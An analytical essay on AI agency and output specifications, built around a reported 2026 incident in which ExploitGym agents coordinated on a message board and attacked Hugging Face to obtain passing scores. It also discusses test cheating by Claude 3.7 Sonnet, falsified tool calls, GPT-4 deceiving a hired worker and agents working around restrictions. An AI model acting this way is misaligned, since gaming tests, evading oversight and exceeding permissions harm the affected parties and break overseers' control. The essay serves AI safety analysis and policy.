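The Hugging Face attack is a good case for using both stances. An engineer who knew exactly how OpenAI had set up ExploitGym would know that any correct flag would pass. From the design stance, she would predict that agents with a correct flag would submit it and stop. To predict the attack, she would have to attribute to the agents a goal (a passing score) and a false belief (that a scorer would read the record of their work). She could not have found that belief by studying the test's design, which included no such scorer.

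But the intentional stance doesn't explain why the agents were on a message board. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for each other, and OpenAI trained the internal research model while this was possible. OpenAI later shut down the service they used, but agents built a new board within days of the tests resuming. Fernández-Macías attributes this to training that had rewarded the behaviour. An engineer who wants to prevent another attack needs to know this history at least as much as the agents' goals.

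The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay from November 2026, goes further than Salvaggio in defending literal meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, had said that whether a chess program really "wants" to win is a matter for dictionaries. The essay replies that whether an AI system becomes conscious and has real wants matters for prediction. It may matter for some predictions, such as whether a system would come to hate people. But the goal of a passing score and one mistaken belief seem to explain this attack quite well without any assumption about consciousness.

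### "Civilizations", viruses and advice to journalists

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the attack in a blog post called "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations". He wrote of agents' frustration and of a conspiracy, called the end of a run a "death", and compared one coordinating agent to Philip II of Macedon. Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects that there is no evidence that the agents felt emotion or understood mortality. She says a scientist could describe a virus in the same dramatic way, since infections also involve complicated coordination. Patel replied to critics that he saw no point in avoiding words such as "intention" and "collaboration" when the behaviour is hard to understand without them.

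Each is right about some of the words in dispute. The agent with the email asked others for permission and changed course when one of them objected, which a virus does not do. Agents also gave each other assignments, set up mailboxes and began to sign their messages after one had posted under another's name by mistake. "Coordination" describes all this accurately and helps to predict it. "Brave comrades", another of Patel's phrases, doesn't help to predict anything more, and it suggests feelings that nobody has shown the agents to have. "Civilization" is also misleading, because the agents spent only a few days working on how to cheat in a test.

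The Associated Press warned journalists in September that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It advised them to report on what a system does, how well it performs, who made it and whom it might affect. In *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, an October 2026 column for Columbia Journalism Review, Anika Collier Navaroli cites this advice and agrees with it. She describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and room number. She writes that nobody would say the child had escaped containment, since the child was just good at spotting patterns and highly motivated.

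Her comparison is a good argument against words like "superintelligence" but a poor one against agency, because a child is an agent and motivation is one of the things the Associated Press says AI lacks. The guidance also treats four different questions as one. Whether a system feels is a question about consciousness, while "want" and "understand" have weaker senses that many philosophers and engineers use. Still, the positive half of the advice is useful even to someone who rejects the other half. A reporter can write that agents searched Hugging Face for information about how OpenAI would score them, which tells readers what happened without requiring a theory of mind.

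Reports should also say what instructions the system had. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* gives the example of the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, had hired a worker online and lied to him about having poor eyesight. But researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, given it a false name and a credit card, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. GPT-4 did make up the excuse itself. In the Hugging Face case, the instructions forbade other methods, which makes the agents' conduct more surprising.

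### Human failures and dangerous systems

Olson's more serious complaint is that talk of rogue agents hides what OpenAI did wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them, and OpenAI's own chronology supports this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents then overloaded an internal service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The message board that led to the attack appeared the next day. Salvaggio links to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists whose web address states its thesis that human decisions, rather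 than rogue AI, caused the Hugging Face breach.

Human decisions and a system's own behaviour can both be causes. If an owner leaves the gate open after several complaints and the dog bites a passer-by, the owner is to blame, but it still matters that this dog bites. The Los Angeles Times column takes the human explanation too far when it says that such systems are still under their handlers' control. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, so nobody was using whatever control it had in principle during the attack.

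Most of the writers who deny that the agents had real agency don't conclude that the agents are safe. Fernández-Macías thinks the incident demonstrates "the dangers of developing super-intelligent instruments" and wants effective governance and control. Olson writes that "the danger is real". Like Higgins, both reject step 4 of the input-output argument, that only an agent can do serious damage nobody asked for.

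The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan is less worried. Asked about the Hugging Face attack in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he called existential risk from AI "a made-up risk" and compared it to an alien landing. He is confident despite having argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. His comparison is about extinction, so even if it is fair, it is little help in judging the risk of further break-ins.

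### What incident reports can show about agency

These two well-documented incidents are enough to refute the claim that a system built on a language model never takes a harmful step unless somebody asks for it. They also show that such a system can pursue a goal over many steps while changing its methods.

Incident reports are much weaker evidence of how common the behaviour is. OpenAI launched at least 10,000 agents, so the 700 attackers were at most 7% of the total, but many of the 10,000 may never have found the message board. Among agents that had found it and stayed, over 90% were attackers. Neither percentage shows what the same models would do in an office with their usual safeguards on.

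The reports also depend heavily on what the agents wrote. METR's evidence for what an agent "believed" is the reasoning it generated before it acted, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced the action. AISI has the same difficulty and can't yet tell when its agents took their actions to be real and when they took them to be part of a fictional test.

METR's investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves (about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long), so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, disguised as a routine test, without making clear that the change was deceptive. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified tool calls, though METR found only small and obvious trials.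 OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report, but METR says that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

To find out why the agents behaved as they did, researchers would have to rerun them, changing one thing at a time. For example, they could tell the agents truthfully that nobody would check how they got their flags. If the agents then submitted the flags and did not attack Hugging Face, that would be strong evidence that the false belief had caused the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. They could not run the main model in this case because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and closed it to research.

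## What the input-output description leaves open: how harmful outputs should be constrained

The instructions for ExploitGym allowed only one method, but hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face anyway. We can't say that they misbehaved, or build a system that won't misbehave, without stating which outputs are acceptable in which circumstances. The input-output argument doesn't include such a standard, because it is only about when a system produces output.

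### The missing specification

The input-output description treats a system as a function f from its possible inputs, X, to its possible outputs. To call the system safe is to claim something more. For each input x there is a set of permitted outputs, P(x), and the system always stays inside it:

f(x) ∈ P(x) for every x in X

Because a language model's outputs are drawn at random, the practical requirement is that it produces an output outside P(x) only with some very small probability. An output specification defines what P(x) contains.

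Suppose a system can receive only three inputs and has two possible outputs for each. It could be computing any of 2³ = 8 functions, and all eight produce output only in response to input. If exactly one of the two outputs is harmful in each case, only one of the eight functions avoids harmful outputs entirely. Knowing that the system only responds to input doesn't rule out any of the other seven.

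This exact form of the criticism is reconstructed from arguments made since 2012 about whether AI could be a mere tool. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes close to it in *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*. He accepts that language models are next-token predictors, a description other people find reassuring, and concludes that such predictors "simply aren't built for safety".

The set of permitted outputs is also hard to write down because it depends on facts that may not be in the prompt. A command that deletes a database is harmless on a test machine but disastrous on the machine that holds customers' orders, even if the system receives the same prompt in both cases.

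### Tools and agents

In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation, was looking for a goal that would be safe to give to an extremely powerful AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that anyone could find one. He thought the chance of disaster would be above 90% even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the goal, and he suggested building a tool instead of an agent.

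In Karnofsky's description, agents and tools both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains the calculation to the user, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to trick anybody, because it isn't trying to bring anything about.

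Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied later that year that the tool still lacked a criterion for a good output, since a program can explain a calculation in countless ways and has to select one. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of an illness, and the program answers that he will soon die whatever he does. The patient despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the illness at no cost. If the criterion were a good outcome for the patient instead of an accurate prediction, the program might tell him useful falsehoods. If it were his happiness, the program might steer him towards drugs. Yudkowsky argued that "only make suggestions" does not specify a design until somebody supplies the criterion.

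Karnofsky could answer that the user supplies the constraint by reading the suggestion before acting. *Tools versus agents*, a later response to his post, gives the example of a program that is asked to prevent human suffering and proposes two plans, killing all humans or curing all diseases. Choosing between those is easy, but checking is much harder if the flaw is in step 212 of a plan, or if the suggestion is a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer. Yudkowsky pointed out that people can't work out unaided how such a protein would fold.

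Karnofsky's argument also depends on a programmer being able to separate the calculation from the action. A language model contains no list of scored options like the one in Google Maps, and the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. In an agent loop, however, the separation is easy because the harness can show each tool call to a person instead of carrying it out. So a developer can still run a deployed system as a tool if somebody has the time and knowledge to review the proposed calls.

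The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't keep a person involved in each decision. If the person accounts for a share h of the time each decision takes, a faster machine can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. With h at 50%, the limit is twice as fast. Without the person, this limit disappears, and the gain grows as the machine improves. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, people at first chose most of the moves. As the programs got better, the teams increasingly lost through human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

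Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and how long to spend on a problem. He offers a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, since it can always choose only to answer questions. The proof assumes the agent has trained enough to learn when not to act, and it concerns performance rather than safety.

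He uses Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, to argue against him. The program only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic it describes, and showing each driver the quickest route can slow traffic for everyone in an area. So limiting a system to giving information doesn't settle which information it should give.

AI companies have moved towards agents, as Gwern expected. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI all advertised agents in 2025. They add that a company couldn't reliably make a docile tool even if it wanted to, because engineers choose a training method and get whatever behaviour it rewards. They cite one good piece of evidence for this. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by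 returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, which neither the company nor its users had asked for. Their example of GPT-4 hiring a worker to solve a visual puzzle is weaker, because researchers had told it to hire someone.

### A predictor without goals

Scientist AI is the most developed design for a powerful AI that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three ingredients of agency: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness. Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence, restrict the ability to affect the world, and eliminate the goals.

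One part of Scientist AI generates theories that might explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Given a question or context X and a possible answer Y, the system returns the probability of Y given X. For example, X might describe a patient's symptoms and Y might be "the patient has pneumonia".

A chatbot could give many acceptable replies to the same question, so its training can favour one reply for the effect it has on people. For Scientist AI, each question is supposed to have only one correct answer, the probability determined by its data and starting assumptions, and training pushes the system towards that answer. This output specification is much more exact than Karnofsky's because it permits only one value, though a real network would only approximate that value.

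*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds two requirements to stop goals from entering through training. First, most text goes into the data as a record that somebody made a claim, rather than as a fact, so that the system learns to explain what people want without acquiring the same goals. Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. If a forecast that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money, and the bank then fails, the predictor receives no reward for causing the failure.

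There are cases where the single correct answer disappears. By definition,

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

so if X is impossible, the formula gives 0/0 and any answer fits. The 2025 paper proposes rejecting such questions. Forecasts that influence events are another problem. The bank might have a 5% chance of failing if the system announces 5%, and a 95% chance if it announces 95%, in which case both forecasts would be accurate. Here the proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. An earlier study of purely predictive systems, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), warned of a different trap, in which a model predicts text that another AI would write, without its users realising it. A request for a research paper from ten years in the future might do this.

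Accuracy also doesn't make an answer harmless. If someone asks which valve to close in order to blow up a chemical plant, the most accurate answer is the most dangerous one. The 2026 design therefore includes a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate how likely some specified harm is with and without the answer. It withholds the answer if

log-odds(harm, if it answers) − log-odds(harm, if it doesn't) > α

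where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system stays silent and 1% if it answers. The difference, using natural logarithms, is about 2.3. With α set at 1 the system would withhold the answer, and with α at 3 it would release it. The mathematics doesn't determine which setting is right. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety threshold as something that comes from outside the system, and somebody also has to say what counts as harm.

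Bengio and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that it appears impossible to state the difference between right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every case. Their guardrail would instead consider many plausible interpretations of a safety rule and block an action if it probably violates at least one. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example of how a guardrail would fit into a larger system. An agent proposes installing a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate layer compares the forecast with thresholds that people set in advance.

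One objection is that a dangerous predictor could approve its own dangerous answers. The 2026 paper replies that the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, a pattern that is rare among possible predictors and that training does not reward. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but only under assumptions about the training and about how rare such predictors are. They give requirements for turning ordinary text into records of claims, but no finished method. They also exclude honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

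Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by putting it in an agent loop and asking it at each step what to do next. The design is a serious answer to the worry that a system will develop goals of its own. But its designers still need a separate specification of harm, even for a system without agency.

### One instruction under five kinds of specification

The New Indian Express gives the example of an AI system told to reduce the cost of running a company's computers. If its permissions are too broad, it might shut down machines that the company needs. Karthik Vaidhyanathan, who researches software engineering at IIIT-Hyderabad, says that such a system is pursuing its objective, not rebelling, and doesn't understand limits that people thought were obvious.

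Suppose the company has 200 servers, and 40 of them look idle. Each costs $500 a month, so stopping all 40 would save $20,000 a month. But one of the 40 is idle only until the last day of the month, when it runs the payroll.

**Lists of prohibitions.** In an IT Brew essay on *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, the security officer Garrett Gross recommends that people list what a machine may and may not do and have software enforce the list. The machine can then work quickly, because nobody has to approve each action. A modern example of such a rule is "Don't let an agent delete a production database." That rule would not prevent an agent from shutting down the payroll server. The company could add a rule about payroll, but only if somebody thought of it, and Gross accepts that nobody can imagine every scenario.

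A list of permitted actions fails more safely because it rules out any action nobody thought of. If the system may stop only servers labeled "test", and 25 of the 40 have that label, the company saves $12,500 a month and the staff still get paid. But it misses the $7,000 a month it could have saved by stopping the 14 other servers that really are idle.

A list in a prompt is only an instruction. Electronic Specifier's *AI hasn’t gone rogue. It found the game we actually built* argues that people confuse instructions with constraints. It reports that every leading model AISI tested for hacking skills tried at least one shortcut that was prohibited or outside its task. The confusion occurs in ordinary software too. *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, describes a user who asked an assistant to book gym classes, and the assistant discovered that the booking software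 displayed restrictions but did not enforce them.

**Limits on permissions.** The company could let the system read usage data but not stop servers, so that its output is a list of suggestions. This is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and it works if the person reading the list recognises the payroll server. Alternatively, the company could let the system stop servers but not delete them, which makes a mistake easier to undo. Ramarao Kanneganti, the technology chief of Aganitha AI, describes this as a choice between giving an agent information and giving it authority.

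Permissions have an important advantage over the other methods because they don't depend on what the model outputs. A request to stop a server fails if the system's login isn't allowed to stop servers. But permissions are crude, because a login that can stop 39 useless servers can usually stop a fortieth that is different, and the harness can't distinguish that one unless somebody has labelled it. Permissions also fail if the system finds a way around them, as OpenAI's agents did.

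The system could judge each action by its expected consequences and act only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost. Suppose a payroll failure would cost the company $200,000. If the system estimates a 2% chance that a server runs payroll, stopping it has an expected cost of $4,000 and saves $500, so the system should leave it on. The break-even probability is $500/$200,000, or 0.25%. If the system's estimate is 0.1%, it will stop the server, and if the server does run payroll, the staff won't be paid.

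This method can deal with cases nobody listed, but the result depends on the estimate and on the weight given to the failure. Somebody has to decide how bad it is when 300 people can't pay their rent on time. A guardrail with a fixed limit on the probability of harm would avoid weighing wages against savings, but somebody would have to choose the limit.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave. According to *AI Just Broke Free*, from the investor newsletter Banyan Hill, the Model Spec rules out seeking self-preservation, avoiding shutdown, and accumulating money or passwords as goals in themselves. Anthropic's constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions but relies mostly on the model's judgement. None of these prohibitions covers stopping the payroll server, but both documents call for caution with actions that are hard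 to undo, so a model that followed either would probably ask what an unfamiliar server does before stopping it.

That is what a sensible new employee would do, and no list or permission would produce it. However, a document has no effect by itself, and training only makes a model more likely to follow it. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* cites an Anthropic report of 9 October 2026 on unintended actions by Claude models. The actions included submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, but several cases happened in regular use rather than in tests.

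**Learned graders.** To train a model on written principles, developers can use a model as the judge. Spelda and Stritecky describe one procedure, in which a language model revises unsafe answers according to a set of principles and then decides which of two answers fits the principles better. These choices, mixed with people's preferences, train a reward model, which gives a score r to any answer. In the usual form, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

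P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

so an answer that scores 2 points higher should win about 88% of the time. The reward model then grades the main model's answers during reinforcement learning.

A grader can judge situations that no document mentions, but its specification is now a network that nobody can read. It also has the blind spots of whoever made the comparisons. For example, a judge might compare two reports mid-month. In the first, the system has saved $20,000. In the second, it has saved $12,500 and asked about 15 more servers. The first report looks better, and the payroll failure is still two weeks away. A model trained on enough comparisons of this kind learns to stop the payroll server, which is specification gaming.

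A company should probably combine these methods. A written document or a learned grader can lead the system to ask about the payroll server, and limited permissions can make the damage reversible if it doesn't ask.

### A small chance, many times

An agent loop may run for hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the results. If each step has probability p of a harmful output, and the steps are independent, the chance of no harmful output in n steps is

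(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1% and n at 1,000, the chance of no harmful output is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A system that is safe 99.9% of the time therefore has about a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output in such a run.

| Chance of harm per step | No harm in 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
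| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The table shows how small a per-step rate has to be, but it isn't a forecast, because real steps aren't independent. Suppose that in one run out of 1,000 the system misunderstands its task and then produces harmful output at every step. The average rate per step is still 0.1%, but 99.9% of runs contain no harm. Harm that clusters like this affects fewer runs and does more damage in each. AISI's incident looked more like this, since most of the unsanctioned actions were connected.

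If a check at each step stops nine out of ten harmful outputs, the rate of harmful outputs falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%. But if the check also wrongly stops 1% of harmless outputs, it will interrupt the run about ten times, and a person who has dismissed several false alarms may not read the next one. Marcus and Katie Conrad wrote in 2024 that almost any guardrail has to avoid being either too restrictive or too permissive, and Marcus says that none has managed it so far.

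Measuring p requires a specification of which outputs count as harmful, and somebody has to decide what it says. The specification also has to cover sequences of outputs. If two servers run the same website, stopping either one is harmless, but stopping both takes the website down. A check applied to each command separately would allow both. The input x in P(x) therefore has to include what the system has already done.

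The Eurasia Review article, which is about military systems, defines loss of control as the point at which the responsible people can no longer prevent, interrupt or contain serious actions outside the system's authority in the time available. This standard doesn't require anyone to predict every bad output. In the article's example, an operator cancels a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the cancellation, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps redirecting them. Engineers can test for this failure without knowing what the system intended. Someone still has to define the system's authority and may make a mistake, but an operator can notice the mistake and stop the system, which is easier than foreseeing it.

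### Who has to set the limits

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Andreessen about systems without goals of their own. The Indian Express reports her reply to Yoshua Bengio, who had called the Hugging Face attack a wake-up call about AI agents that cheat and deceive. Dignum argues that software has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and tests its developers chose. When a system deceives people, she says, it is evidence about the developers' safety work, not about a will emerging in the software. She wants mandatory testing before release, mandatory incident reporting, liability for foreseeable harm, and enforceable conditions that a company must meet before releasing a system that can act on its own.

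In her view, if a system only turns inputs into outputs, the people who built and deployed it must say which outputs are acceptable, so the input-output description isn't defective for leaving that out. Gross takes a similar view of *WarGames*, where the trouble comes from people who didn't plan for the worst case. Kanneganti says that people can delegate work to AI but not responsibility.

This is a good answer to the question of who should write the specification, but it doesn't help much with what to write. For example, a company that accepts full responsibility for its cost-cutting system still has to work out how to protect a payroll server it has forgotten about.

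Dignum's claim about purposes is also too strong if it means that developers know what they have chosen. Mazeika and colleagues found consistent patterns of choice that no developer had specified, and Anthropic didn't choose for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to cheat on tests. Developers choose the training, which can produce behaviour that surprises them. This doesn't excuse them, since a company that can't predict what its product will do has a reason to test it more thoroughly. But enforcing developers' duties won't be enough without research into how to meet them. Dignum doesn't seem to disagree. She objects to treating technical research as the main solution and warns against pursuing it without also enforcing developers' duties.

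### Laws that don't depend on agency

Legislators have begun to constrain AI systems without deciding whether the systems are agents. The European Union's AI Act covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence their surroundings. The Act uses this definition to determine which systems its rules cover, although some people use a similar description to argue that there is nothing to worry about. The definition mentions objectives, which may be "explicit or implicit", but a system doesn't need to have chosen them. The Act also bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

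The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so courts will have to fill in part of the output specification case by case.

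The directive would do little to help the company with the payroll server, because only individuals can claim under it. If a similar assistant deleted the company's accounts, the company would have to rely on its contract or on other law. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use professionally, so a family might have a claim if an assistant deleted its photographs to save on storage.

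California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses the dispute over agency more directly. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it. If the cost-cutting system shuts down a service that a customer depends on and the customer sues, the defendant can't use the system's autonomy as a defence.

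Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* calls liability for AI agents a grey area, since the developer, the infrastructure provider, the company that deployed the system and the user might each be liable. AB 316 prevents them from shifting liability to the AI system, but how they would divide it among themselves is still unclear.

Liability also applies after the harm has occurred. It gives companies a reason to write good specifications but no guidance on how to write them, and it is a weak deterrent if the damage would be greater than the company could pay.

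### Does "agent" specify any more?

A defender of the input-output argument can reply that calling a system an agent doesn't specify which outputs are acceptable any more than saying it only responds to input does. Two agents could share the goal of cutting costs, with one permitted to stop only test servers and the other permitted to stop everything.

The defender is right that we can know a system's goal, meaning what it tends to bring about, without having a specification of what it is allowed to do. This is true even when the goal sounds harmless, as "cut our computing costs" does.

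But the two descriptions predict different ways for a specification to fail. Suppose there are five ways to reach a savings target, all of them harmful, and the company has prohibited four and overlooked the fifth. A device that picks one of the five at random, and stops if the software blocks it, does harm 20% of the time. A goal-directed system that tries another way whenever the software blocks it will end up using the fifth every time. Kanneganti makes the same point with an AI agent that has to clean a house but is permitted to enter only by the front door. If the door is locked, an older system stops, a more capable one looks for a spare key, and a still more capable one may look for another way in.

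So a list of prohibitions that is good enough for a device may be nearly useless against a goal-directed system, while a list of permitted actions works about equally well against both if the software enforces it. Developers therefore have a practical reason to find out how goal-directed a system is, using tests like those of Kenton and colleagues or Everitt and colleagues, before they decide how to constrain it.
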